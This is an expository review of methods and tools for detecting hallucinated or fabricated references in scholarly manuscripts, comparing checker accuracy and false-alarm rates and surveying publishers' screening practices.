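Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, contrast the Lancet audit, which started from identifiers, with the study by Zhao and colleagues, which started from titles; each method works best where the other is weak.

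Looking up an identifier takes one query and returns one record. If that record has the right title and authors, the reference is sound, even if the title is so common that a title search would return dozens of articles. The method also helps with a badly shortened title, because the program only has to decide whether it and the title in the record refer to the same article. But the method doesn't work for references without an identifier, and an identifier that returns no record doesn't show that the work is invented.

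Searching by title works for almost every reference to a scholarly work. Sakai and colleagues chose it for HalluCiteChecker because authors often abbreviate names and journals and omit DOIs, but usually give titles in full. However, a real reference can look fabricated if the databases don't include it or its title has been reworded. Zhao and colleagues could account for such errors by subtracting the rate of unmatched references from before ChatGPT, but an editor with one manuscript has no such baseline and needs to know whether each reference is real.

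A journal should therefore use both identifiers and searches, as İlter's program does. The program tries the DOI first, then the paper's identifier on the preprint server arXiv, and then searches Crossref and OpenAlex. This order clears most sound references quickly, and the program reports that it found nothing only after a search has failed.

A reference can have a correct identifier and still be wrong. Two of the 13 fabricated references that İlter found had the right arXiv identifier for a real paper but an altered title and invented or added authors. A program that checked only whether the identifier worked would have passed both. It is debatable whether such a reference is fabricated or just a very bad error under the Lancet audit's definition, but an editor would want to see it either way.

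### When the manuscript has no identifiers

A submitted manuscript may have DOIs for only some of its references, and software can look for the missing ones. Crossref's *How do I create reference links* recommends a web form, Simple Text Query, into which an editor can paste a reference list to find DOIs. Crossref also has a plug-in that does this in Open Journal Systems, free software that many small journals use.

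These tools are designed to add links to real references, so a returned DOI shows only that the software found something similar. Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* describes about 150,000 links in its own database that pointed wrongly to Springer Nature works. Crossref's automatic matching produced about three quarters of them, and publishers supplied the rest. One cause was that the references gave "1" as the first page of articles in online journals that use article numbers instead of page numbers.

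An editor who uses such a tool to check that a reference exists must therefore still compare the titles, because a chance match on volume and page could make the Schleider article look verified.

A journal also has to check the kinds of reference that the audit skipped. The databases cover websites, books, reports and theses poorly, so many real references to them will go unmatched. İlter's program puts web pages, software and datasets in a separate category so that they aren't listed as suspected fabrications. A journal could do the same and ask authors to supply working links for such sources.

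### Parsing faults and the language model

By this point the program has a list of references that do not match any record well, some only because it misread them. The audit looked for typical patterns of such errors and removed the references that showed them. In İlter's study, for example, a DOI that ends in "URL" or "http" includes text that came after it, and a DOI that ends at "10.48550/ar" is cut short. Repairing such a DOI and looking it up again is better than dropping the reference, which could still be fabricated.

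The audit team then used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, to tell fabrications from formatting differences among the remaining mismatches. The team did not train it for the task. The depression article shows why this step needs a language model. A model can work out that "ID" stands for intellectual disabilities and that "young adults" is a loose version of "the transition to early adulthood". The similarity score only compares characters, so these count as dozens of differences.

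The audit's model screened the references before the search in four indexes, so if it wrongly dismissed an invented article as a formatting difference, no later step could catch the error. The search could still clear a real article that the model had wrongly kept. This order suited a study meant to avoid exaggerating the problem. A journal has more to lose from a missed fabrication and should keep the references that the model dismisses, marked as probable reference errors, so that the author can at least correct them.

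The model also needs records to compare the reference with. If an editor asks a chatbot without search whether a reference exists, it has to answer from memory, which is how hallucinated references arise. *CITECHECK* (2026) tested a system that retrieves candidate records and then has a model compare them with the reference. The system was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than the best language model asked to judge the references directly, even though that model was given worked examples.

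RefChecker sends suspicious references to a language model with web search, which looks for the exact title, authors and place of publication. This can find reports, theses and small journals that the databases lack. But the web also contains copies of false references. A search for the Schleider article may now lead to the Nature feature that exposed it, and the model must not treat that mention as proof that the article exists. A page counts as evidence only if it belongs to the publisher, a library or an archive that holds the work itself.

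### Sorting the results

The program can now mark each reference as verified if a record matches it, as a reference error if the work exists but some details are wrong, or as not found if no search found the work. The depression article should be marked as a reference error and the Schleider article as not found.

İlter argues for another category, "not checked", for references where at least one search failed to run. Free databases limit how many requests they accept, and a busy server may return nothing. When this happens, the AtomGPT checker gives the reference a score of zero, which falls in the band for "likely hallucinated". A real article could become a suspected fabrication because a search failed. CheckIfExist reduces the risk by waiting 0.8 seconds between references, and any checker could run failed searches again later.

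References that only partly match a record also need attention. İlter's program labelled a reference a partial match when the closest title it found was between 50% and 85% similar. Eight of the 13 fabricated references fell into this group because their titles resembled those of real works, so a person who checked only the "not found" and mismatched references would have missed most of the fabrications.

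A person makes the final check, because most of the references that a program flags are not fabricated. İlter reviewed 326 references by hand and found 13 fabricated ones. Most of the others were real works, and 79 were web pages, reports and similar material that the program had failed to recognise. Denny and colleagues found that most of the suspicious references in the computing education papers they studied were valid variants, mismatched details or ordinary irregularities.

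The journalists at Nature searched the archives of the cited journal as the last step of their manual checks. This step settles whether the Schleider article exists as cited, because the table of contents for volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* is fixed and would have to list an article on pages 351 to 378. There is no such list for books, theses and articles in journals without an online archive, so some references will remain uncertain even after a careful search.

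*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* added a useful step. When their first search in Google Scholar failed, the researchers searched for the full list of authors before trying the full title. This is the quickest way to find works like the depression article, whose authors are probably correct even though the title is not. An editor who searches only for the printed title may wrongly conclude that the article doesn't exist.

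### Three free checkers compared

CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker and RefChecker are all open source, so a journal can inspect and change their rules. They differ a good deal in where they search and what they count as a match.

| | CheckIfExist | HalluCiteChecker | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | Crossref first, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | Stored copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology |
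| Title | Searches further if the best score is below 70; accepts that the work exists above 50 | Must be at least 90% similar | Compares titles but tolerates small variations in form |
| Authors | Lowers the score for names that do not match | Ignores them | Flags a reference with three or more authors if fewer than 60% match |
| Large language model | None in the matching | None | Reads difficult lists and searches the web for suspicious references |

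CheckIfExist retrieves the three best matches from Crossref. If the top match scores below 70 or shows any discrepancy, the program also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists from all three databases. It adds ten points if at least two authors match across the databases. It penalises wrong authors heavily because language models often invent them. A reference with a perfect title but no correct author gets a confidence score of at most 50 out of 100, before further deductions for each invented name.

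HalluCiteChecker would pass the same reference, since it compares only titles. Manuscripts under review are confidential, and some conferences restrict the use of generative AI on them, so Sakai and colleagues built a program that runs on an ordinary laptop without sending anything to an outside service. As a result, its default databases cover a narrow range of subjects. The ACL Anthology covers research on language processing, DBLP covers computer science, and arXiv has little clinical medicine. With these defaults, the program would flag both the Schleider article and the depression article, along with most of the sound references in a medical paper. A medical journal would have to load its own list of titles, which the program allows.

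RefChecker has the most elaborate rules. It flags a reference for closer inspection if it is missing from the databases, if too few authors match, if a DOI or arXiv identifier leads to another paper, or if a web link is broken or leads to the wrong paper. A wrong year or a different version of the journal's name is not enough to flag a reference. The language model then searches the web and rates the chance that the reference is a hallucination as likely, uncertain or unlikely. It would probably rate the Schleider article as a likely hallucination and, if it found the real title, the depression article as an unlikely one. A journal can store the databases on its own computers, but the web search still requires a language model, usually from an outside company.

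All three programs wrongly flagged many real references in a small test by Badalova and Mayr. In a sample output from RefChecker's documentation, the program reports an error in a reference to a real paper because the author list has "Minh-Thang Luong" where the database has "Thang Luong". It reports a wrong DOI or title under the same heading. An editor who wants to know whether the cited works exist should therefore start with RefChecker's ratings from the web search and leave the list of errors for the author or copy-editor.

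## How accurate the checkers are, and how much work false alarms make

The free checkers find most bad references, but they also flag many good ones. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr of the GESIS social science institute in Cologne ran five of these checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They also verified each reference by hand and judged 71 sound and 33 problematic.

The five checkers were CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker, RefChecker, Hallucinator and HalRef (Hallucinated Reference Finder). Hallucinator searches about nine sources, including PubMed. HalRef takes either a PDF in the two-column format of the Association for Computational Linguistics or a ready-made bibliography file.

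| Tool | Problematic references flagged, of 33 | Recall | Sound references flagged, of 71 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags did not help identify problematic references in this test. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problematic references. With RefChecker, CheckIfExist and Hallucinator, about half of all flags pointed to a real problem. That share would be much lower at a journal, where far fewer references are problematic than the nearly one-third in this test.

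The test is too small to rank the tools precisely. RefChecker caught only one more problematic reference than CheckIfExist, and allowing for sampling error alone, its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 62%. One document supplied 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 problematic ones, so the results mostly reflect how the tools handled one reference list.

Besides references that nobody could verify, "problematic" covers real works cited with the wrong title, authors, journal, DOI or publication status, many of which would count as reference errors in the Lancet audit. HalluCiteChecker doesn't check authors, so its 55% probably understates how well it finds works that don't exist.

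A false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a flag. RefChecker screened 26 of the references in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a paper on another subject. It reported no errors but issued 19 warnings, all about harmless differences such as a preprint that had since appeared in a journal. That makes 19 false alarms if warnings count as flags, and none if only errors do. Badalova and Mayr advise checking warnings by hand too, so their rates probably describe the work of an editor who looks into everything a program reports. A check that reports only serious problems should raise fewer false alarms.

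### Developers' own tests

Developers report much lower false-alarm rates. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested a checker of the same name, in which a language model compares each reference with search results from Google and Google Scholar. Their test set from real manuscripts has 2,889 sound references and 467 faulty ones. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, reran CiteAudit on this set with another language model and compared it with their own checker.

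In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) ran their program Hallucinator on 50 NeurIPS papers already known to contain hallucinated references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested language models and their own program, bibtex-updater, on machine-learning references. They made most of the faulty references themselves by altering real ones.

| Checker | Tested by | Recall | False-alarm rate |
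|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5.2% |
| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | Tong and colleagues | 77% | 4.2% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | Tong and colleagues | 81% | 1.9% |
| Hallucinator | Stringhini and Blackburn | 96% of a known list | 2.6% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 3.7% |
| AtomGPT | Neralla and colleagues | 94% | not measured |

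Hallucinator's false-alarm rate was 39% in the independent test and 2.6% in its developers' test. The developers had tuned it on computing papers and tested it on NeurIPS papers, which mostly cite work that its databases cover. Only 10 of the 2,649 references were real works that it read correctly but could not find anywhere. Its recall figure is based on a list of 100 hallucinated references from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software. Authors had since corrected 26 of them, and Hallucinator flagged 71 of the remaining 74. It also flagged 36 hallucinated references that GPTZero had not listed, so recall measured against that list provides little information about fabrications that neither program found.

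CiteAudit, CiteAnchor, bibtex-updater and AtomGPT were tested on references supplied as separate entries, so the tests did not include reading PDFs, a major source of false alarms.

The AtomGPT test used 100 confirmed fabrications and no sound references, so, as Neralla and colleagues point out, a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. AtomGPT flagged 94, but it labelled 28 of those only "partial", so an editor who looked only at references labelled "likely hallucinated" would have seen 66. The six that it passed had titles almost identical to those of real works. For two of these, the program had failed to extract the authors, so it checked only the title.

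The best-known figure for CiteAudit is an accuracy of 97.2%, which The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* took from the first version of the paper. The current version gives 94.9% for references from real manuscripts. Accuracy, the share of all references that a program judges correctly, is a poor guide here because most references are sound. A program that passed every reference in this test set would catch no fabricated ones but still be 86% accurate. If one in 400 references in a journal's submissions were fabricated, the same program would be 99.75% accurate.

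Most of the faulty references in the CiteAudit set point to real works, so they are not fabricated in the Lancet audit's sense. Tong and colleagues checked 423 of them and traced 252 to a real work. In 185 of those 252, only the author names were wrong. CiteAnchor flagged 92% of the 171 untraceable references as faulty, so its overall recall of 81% understates how well it detects references to works that don't exist.

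CiteAudit's recall fell from 95% to 77% when Tong and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna and kept the same instructions. With a smaller open model, it fell to 48%. A published accuracy figure therefore applies only to one combination of program and model, and a journal that buys a checker should ask which model the supplier tested it with and whether the checker still uses that model.

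Russinovich and colleagues scanned accepted conference papers with RefChecker and, using their narrow definition, usually found that fewer than 1% of the references were likely hallucinations. If that share comes straight from the program, its false-alarm rate on those papers must also have been below about 1%, since every false alarm is a flag. The 51% in the independent test comes from the same program, so the difference must be largely due to the papers tested, the input format and what each team counted as a flag.

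### Asking a general-purpose model

To test chatbots as reference checkers, Shi and colleagues pasted reference lists into three models released in 2025. GPT-5.2 caught 78% of the faulty references from real manuscripts but flagged 48% of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 75% and flagged 26% of the sound ones, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 75% and flagged 14%.

The results were also unpredictable. In a second test, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 sound references taken from official bibliographic records, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of them. Shi and colleagues found that the models did not reliably search the web even when told to.

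Newer models can raise fewer false alarms without being more useful. In October 2026 Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge the references without looking anything up. It wrongly flagged 1.9% of the sound ones, the same rate as CiteAnchor, but caught only 26% of the faulty ones.

Even the same model's false-alarm rate can change over time. Kim and colleagues measured a rate of 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and 15.4% on 2 September. In a separate experiment with four models, rewording the instructions changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models also raised more false alarms on papers published after they were trained. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of references to papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, because it tended to treat anything unfamiliar as fake.

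### The workload at one journal

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a year with 40 references each, and 50 of the manuscripts contain two fabricated references apiece. That makes 100 fabricated references among 40,000. A checker with 90% recall would find 90 of them, and its false-alarm rate determines how many of the 39,900 sound references it would also flag. The table compares a false-alarm rate of 2%, close to the best in the developers' tests, with a rate of 0.1%.

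| | False-alarm rate 2% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | 798 | 40 |
| Precision | 10% | 69% |
| Sound manuscripts with at least one flag | 55% | 4% |
| Staff time at five minutes a flag | 74 hours | 11 hours |

At the 2% false-alarm rate, about 10% of flags are correct (90 ÷ (90 + 798)). For half of them to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.23%.

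A checker that correctly passes a sound reference 98% of the time has a 0.98^40, or about 45%, chance of passing all 40 in a manuscript. The other 55% of sound manuscripts, about 527 of 950, would get at least one false flag. This assumes that false alarms occur independently. In practice they cluster in certain manuscripts, so fewer manuscripts would get a false flag, but some would get many.

Seventy-four hours is about two weeks' work for one person. A large publisher can spare the staff for each journal of this size, but a journal run by volunteers may not be able to. The low precision worries me more than the hours, because staff who find nothing wrong with nine flags out of ten may start to dismiss them without looking. At the rates RefChecker had in the independent test, the journal would get about 20,000 false flags and need 1,700 hours, roughly a full-time job.

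Five minutes per flag is an assumption. Stringhini and Blackburn sorted their 172 flags "in a matter of minutes", using a display that links each flag to a Google Scholar search. But one hallucinated reference in a conference submission named a programme chair as author. It was so plausible that the chair had to check their own publication record to be sure they hadn't written it.

A journal can tolerate missing some fabricated references if it mainly wants to identify the manuscripts that contain them. If a manuscript contains two and the checker has a 90% chance of catching each, it will miss both only 1% of the time, provided that the misses are independent. Even at 70% recall, it would flag 91% of such manuscripts. Accepting lower recall to reduce false alarms can therefore be worthwhile, except for manuscripts with a single fabricated reference, where a miss lets the whole manuscript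 through.

Leaving out partial matches to reduce false alarms can be a bad trade-off. In İlter's audit, it would have cut the number of flags from 326 to 49 and the false-alarm rate from about 3.5% to about 0.5%, but it would have missed 8 of the 13 fabrications.

No checker came close to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in its developers' tests, but Frontiers' in-house tool, which flags around 5% of manuscripts, may already achieve it. If the manuscripts have about 40 references each and false alarms occur at random, the tool wrongly flags at most about 0.13% of sound references, even if every flag is false. Frontiers may achieve this by reporting only the most suspicious cases, and the share of fabricated references its tool catches is unknown.

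### Where false alarms come from

Stringhini and Blackburn sorted Hallucinator's 65 false alarms by cause. In 32 cases, the program misread the reference or failed to match it because of how the author formatted the PDF. For instance, a hyphen at a line break stayed in the title, or the journal's name ran into it. In 23 cases, the authors did not match. In the remaining 10, the work was missing from the databases and an exact web search did not find it.

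Books and reports cause many of the author mismatches. A reference to a chapter in an edited book may name the book's editors instead of the chapter's authors. A company's report may appear under the company's name in one place and under a long list of staff in another. OpenAI's GPT-4 report and DeepSeek's reports caused six of the 23 mismatches. Databases caused eight more, when services such as Crossref returned a record with no authors.

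Reading source files avoids most misreadings but not the other causes of false alarms. Of the 313 references that İlter checked by hand and did not class as fabricated, 189 were real works that a closer search found, sometimes under a later title, and 79 were grey literature. Another 19 were real works missing from the indexes, and 18 had damaged entries. Four more were real works cited with an altered title or author name, and four remained unresolved.

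Articles in regional and non-English journals are particularly hard to check. The indexes cover many of these journals poorly, and an author's English translation of a title may match no record. A manual check may also be inconclusive. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* warns that even searching the journal's own site requires care with translations and with journals that are hard to access.

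AI tools can also cause checkers to flag works that exist. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for complete bibliography entries. All three models could search the web, yet only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every detail. Accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous ones. An author who has read a paper and uses AI only to format the reference can therefore end up with one that looks invented. Flagging that reference helps a copy-editor, but it also takes up the time of an editor looking for fabricated works.

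### Which authors bear the cost

False alarms are most likely to affect authors who cite books, official reports, older works and journals outside the main English-language indexes. These authors include many people in the humanities, law and the social sciences, and researchers who study a country or region through its own literature.

A single average rate can hide large differences between types of source. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 0.5% of well-indexed journal articles and 20% of everything else. A manuscript that cites 40 indexed articles would get, on average, one false flag in every five submissions. One that cites 25 indexed articles and 15 books, reports and local journals would average about three false flags per submission. These rates are invented, and the published tests can't supply real ones because they draw mostly on English-language papers in computing.

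False alarms bring these authors delay, extra correspondence and suspicion. Kim and colleagues call a flag "an accusation against a named author" and recommend treating it only as a reason for a person to look at the reference. A journal could spare these authors by exempting books and local journals from the check, but a fabricated reference could then pass if it were presented as a book. The high rate of hallucinated references on SSRN, which serves the social sciences and law, is a good reason not to exempt whole fields.

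### What reduces false alarms

Searching more databases helps only if the program checks all of them before it flags a reference. Kim and colleagues let language models make up to five lookups per reference, and the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. With the lookups, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 43%. Every database lacks some real works, so if one missing record is enough to flag a reference, each additional database adds false alarms. It is better to flag a reference only if every database lacks it or if its details contradict a record.

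Splitting the work into two stages reduced false alarms much further. In the same study, bibtex-updater used fixed rules to settle the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the false-alarm rate to 3.7% with 99% recall. Kim and colleagues regard this as a best-case result because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test.

Tong and colleagues measured the value of web search by removing parts of CiteAnchor one at a time. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The full program scored 0.841. The score dropped to 0.734 without search engines, 0.773 without bibliographic databases, and 0.761 without separate rules for papers, books and web pages. It fell furthest, to 0.643, when the language model received the same records but gave its verdict in one step, without first comparing each field.

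In a second pass, the program searches more thoroughly for the references it has flagged. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini used web search to check 75 references that the researchers' program had classed as hallucinated, and judged 8 of them real. Language models had written all 75, so most were probably fabricated. Most of a journal's flags are false alarms, so a second pass could clear a larger share of them.

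At the example journal, a second pass would have to clear 19 out of 20 false flags to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%. It would also have to keep the true flags, because wrongly clearing a tenth of them would lower recall from 90% to 81%.

The computing cost is small compared with staff time. CiteAnchor uses paid web searches only when the databases fail, and it checked 3,356 references for about $12. At that rate, the journal's 40,000 references would cost roughly $140. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large RefChecker scan at about four cents a paper, or about $40 for 1,000 manuscripts.

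Before relying on a checker, a journal can measure the false-alarm rate in its own field by running the checker on papers it published before ChatGPT came out, much as Zhao and colleagues did to get their baseline. Nearly every reference flagged as non-existent in those papers will be a false alarm. A hundred papers with 40 references each would produce about 80 false flags at a rate of 2% and about four at 0.1%. The rate will be somewhat higher for new submissions, because copy-editors have not yet tidied their references.

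## Where journals and publishers run the check, and with which tools

Once a journal knows how often its checker raises false alarms, it has to decide whether to run the check before the author submits, on submission, during editorial review, or after acceptance. Checking earlier saves reviewers more work, but it also means checking more manuscripts that the journal will reject anyway.

The journal in the earlier example receives 1,000 manuscripts a year and uses a checker with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. Suppose its editors reject half of the manuscripts without review and eventually publish 300. If fabricated references are equally common at every stage, the workload looks like this:

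| When the check runs | Manuscripts checked | Flags | Staff time at five minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| On submission | 1,000 | 888 | 74 hours |
| After the editor's first reading, before peer review | 500 | 444 | 37 hours |
| After acceptance | 300 | 266 | 22 hours |

The check can run after the editor's first reading, which halves the work and is still before peer review, as the Lancet audit asked. But authors rejected at first reading never hear about their fabricated references and may send the same references to another journal.

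### Before submission

Authors can fix a bad reference more easily than anyone else. If they have a copy of the cited work, they can resolve a flagged reference in seconds, and a flag at this stage is not an accusation. Publishers also hold authors responsible for their references. For example, IOP Publishing's *Generative AI tools* allows authors to format and check references with AI tools but requires them to verify every cited source against the original.

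Authors can use some of the same tools as editors, including the free web-based checker CheckIfExist. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who looks for fabricated papers, worked with the French research agency CNRS on another tool, bibCheck. According to Naddaf and Quill, it checks whether a cited work exists or has been retracted, and CNRS scientists can use it for free. SciFlow (2026), an online writing platform for universities and publishers, announced in March that it would add Grounded AI's checker, Veracity, later that year.

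Topaz's mishap showed that a careful author can miss a fabricated reference, and there are similar cases. Brett Duane, a dental public health researcher in Dublin, co-wrote a paper that cited a garbled version of one of Cabanac's preprints. He told Naddaf and Quill that the authors had verified the references ChatGPT suggested, but that a corrupted one got into the paper during drafting. The psychologist Marie Atallah published an article in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. She told Retraction Watch in March 2026 that she had collected her sources in a reference manager, but that hallucinated ones appeared each time she refined the draft. She said she then submitted the wrong version.

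Authors should check the exact file they will upload, after their last use of an AI tool, because checking an earlier draft may only give them false confidence.

A journal can't tell whether an author has checked their references. An author who invents references on purpose can also run a free checker repeatedly and change the list until it passes. Checks by authors can reduce the number of fabricated references that reach a journal, but they can't replace the journal's own check.

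### On submission

Kim Eggleton heads peer review and research integrity at IOP Publishing, a physics publisher in Bristol. In *The unseen work that helps peer reviewers make a difference*, Eggleton (2026) argues for checking papers before peer review because reviewers are experts in science, not forensic investigators. Reviewers are also hard to find. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for each completed review, up from 2.3 in 2018. Eggleton's argument covers all kinds of early screening, including checks for plagiarism and manipulated images. It applies particularly well to references because looking up a title takes little scientific expertise and is therefore a poor use of a reviewer's time.

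The main argument against checking references at submission is the workload. Journals have the most manuscripts to check at that stage, and the reference lists have not yet been cleaned up, so they produce more false alarms.

Some publishers were running automated reference checks before the Lancet audit appeared in May 2026. Frontiers, an open-access publisher, has an integrity tool called AIRA that runs more than 40 checks before peer review, according to its page *Research integrity*. In April 2026, Naddaf and Quill reported that an in-house tool at Frontiers, presumably AIRA, checked manuscripts for hallucinated citations at submission.

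A headline in the newspaper that 林 writes for named Frontiers as the publisher of a cancer paper with 60% of its references allegedly fabricated. This appears to be the 2025 paper in the Lancet audit that had 18 fabricated references out of 30. The tool may not have tested for hallucinated references when the paper was submitted, so the case is weak evidence about how well the tool works now.

IOP Publishing also started before the audit. In April, Eggleton told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher was using Grounded AI's tool to screen submissions to all the journals it owns. In July, *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it* (Eggleton, 2026) quoted the audit's figures and described checks for hallucinated references at submission. It named the tool as Alchemist Review, without explaining how the two products are related.

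Eggleton stresses that the software only flags possible problems. Staff at IOP Publishing then check whether the cited work exists and supports the claim, and whether the errors suggest carelessness or manipulation. Telling carelessness from manipulation is the hardest part, because every author they question says the errors were careless.

### What the other large publishers have announced

Springer Nature launched a reference checker in April 2025, more than a year before the audit, but it checks whether references are relevant, not whether they exist. *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio* (2025) reports that the company uses it on submissions to almost all its journals and books. If several references look irrelevant, the research integrity group checks the manuscript by hand and decides whether to withdraw it.

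A relevance check will probably miss most hallucinated references, because language models usually invent works that fit the subject. The 18 fabrications in the cancer paper closely matched its topic, so such a check would have been unlikely to flag them.

In March 2026 Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Retraction Watch that the company was "actively exploring" hallucinated references. He said they are harder to detect than they seem because authors write references in many ways and often leave out DOIs, and simple tools flag real works. The independent tests of free checkers support his account. IOP Publishing faced the same difficulties but went ahead with checks, using people to verify the flagged references.

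Two publishers described their plans to Retraction Watch when the audit came out on 7 May 2026. Taylor & Francis said it was investing in "technology, specialist staff and processes" to catch problematic citations. PLOS, a non-profit open-access publisher, said it was "exploring options for system-wide reference integrity screening". Neither publisher named a tool or gave a starting date in its statement. At least one Taylor & Francis editor, Alison Johnston, was already looking up suspicious references by hand in January.

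Elsevier has said more about its screening, but little of it concerns whether cited works exist. Genova (2025), in *Enhancing research integrity through advanced technologies and expert oversight*, described more than 100 warning signs that Elsevier's integrity team had identified, some under the heading "reference integrity". The article mentions hallucinated references only as one of the problems that investigations can find after publication.

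In March 2026 Elsevier extended a screening tool called Check Integrity to nearly 2,000 journals. *Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility* (2026) lists unauthorised changes of authorship and editors' conflicts of interest as examples of the problems the tool screens for.

On 13 November 2026, Elsevier announced that it had bought Clear Skies, a company that detects research misconduct, and was widening Check Integrity to cover "citation patterns", among other things. *Elsevier enhances research integrity capabilities with Clear Skies acquisition* adds that some journals already have the expanded version and the rest will get it over the coming months. A program can look for suspicious citation patterns, such as many references to one group of authors, without testing whether the cited works exist. None of these announcements commits Elsevier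 to checking that cited works exist.

The Lancet journals, which Elsevier publishes, appear to run an automated reference check. In July 2026 the deputy editor Sabine Kleinert described their automated screening to 林 but didn't say whether it began before or after the audit.

Kleinert also warned that current tools can't reliably recognise lifelike AI-generated references, and called on publishers to work together to improve detection methods. Famous authors and a plausible topic can fool a reader but don't help an invented title match a database record, so her warning applies mainly to titles that nearly copy those of real works, like the six that the AtomGPT checker missed.

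Wiley and Sage have been vaguer about their checks. In April, spokespeople for Wiley, Sage, Elsevier, Springer Nature and Taylor & Francis told Naddaf and Quill that they check references as part of screening and editing, which could mean anything from looking up every title to correcting the punctuation. The checks let some fabrications through. Each of the five publishers had more than five publications in Nature's sample with references that the journalists could not validate. Wiley and Sage did not answer Retraction Watch in May before its short deadline, so the April statement remains the best evidence of what they do.

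### Checks built into submission systems

Journals that can't develop their own software can use a check built into their submission system. ALPSP's *eWorkflow partners with Grounded AI to integrate Veracity* (2025) reported a May 2025 announcement that one such system, eWorkflow, would screen every manuscript with Veracity. According to an undated Knowledgespeak report on the Beilstein-Institut, a German foundation that publishes chemistry journals, eleven publishers and software vendors were using Veracity on submissions.

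Veracity is now available in ScholarOne Manuscripts, a submission system owned by the technology company Silverchair. Editors can see its results alongside ScholarOne's other integrity checks, according to Hansen's announcement of 29 September 2026, *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis*. The tool looks for retracted works, checks DOIs, dates, authors and journal names against the records, and flags sources that are hard to verify. It also assesses whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it.

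The announcement shows what the companies offer, but not how well it works. Nature's journalists cleared 22 of the 100 publications that Grounded AI ranked as most suspicious, so editors who use the tool can expect to clear some of its top-ranked cases too.

ScholarOne gained a second checker, ReviewerZero, on 22 October 2026. It checks every reference in a new submission for "retracted, unverifiable, or fabricated citations", according to Hansen (2026), in *ReviewerZero Joins the Silverchair Universe, Bringing Integrity Checks from Submission Through Revision*. It also screens manuscripts revised after review.

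Some citation checkers don't test whether the cited works exist. Dimensions Citation Check, which Digital Science launched in June 2026, looks for authors who cite themselves, according to UKSG's *Digital Science launches Dimensions Citation Check API for self-citation risk screening* (2026). Molecular Connections' *Hallucinated References Are a Growing Industry Crisis. Here's How We’re Solving It* (2026) advertises a service aimed at references to works that don't exist, and quotes the Lancet audit to show the need for it. An editor buying a checker needs to know whether it looks up every cited work and what it reports when it finds nothing.

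### Does the STM Integrity Hub test whether references exist?

The STM Integrity Hub is the largest shared screening service described here. STM, a trade association of academic publishers, runs it mainly to detect manuscripts from paper mills. STM (2026) reports that more than 50 publishers use the Hub and that it screens 200,000 papers a month, of which about 1,000 (0.5%) are intercepted for suspected paper-mill activity. These figures date from September 2025, although STM published them in June 2026.

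The Hub does check references, but the checks that STM and others have described are not meant to find fabricated ones. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024) explains that publishers can use the Hub to see whether a manuscript's references appear in the Retraction Watch database, which lists retracted papers. STM's *Integrity Hub continues to gain momentum with inclusion of PubPeer database* says the Hub can also compare references with PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published work.

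Both comparisons detect real papers with known problems. An invented article will normally appear in neither database, so it will pass. An existence check instead flags a reference that no database has.

The Hub connects to 20 independent tools, and STM lets each publisher decide which outside tools to switch on. One of these tools may check whether a manuscript's references exist, but STM doesn't list this among the Hub's functions. IOP Publishing uses the Hub to spot patterns across publishers and relies on Alchemist Review for problems with references. A publisher's membership in the Hub therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked up the references.

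### The screening for ICLR 2026

Few organisations have published figures from a check on submissions. One exception is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Alex Cui, chief technology officer of GPTZero, told Naddaf and Quill that his company screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026. Its tool searched the web and scholarly databases and flagged 9,000 citations, about 1.3%, for people to check.

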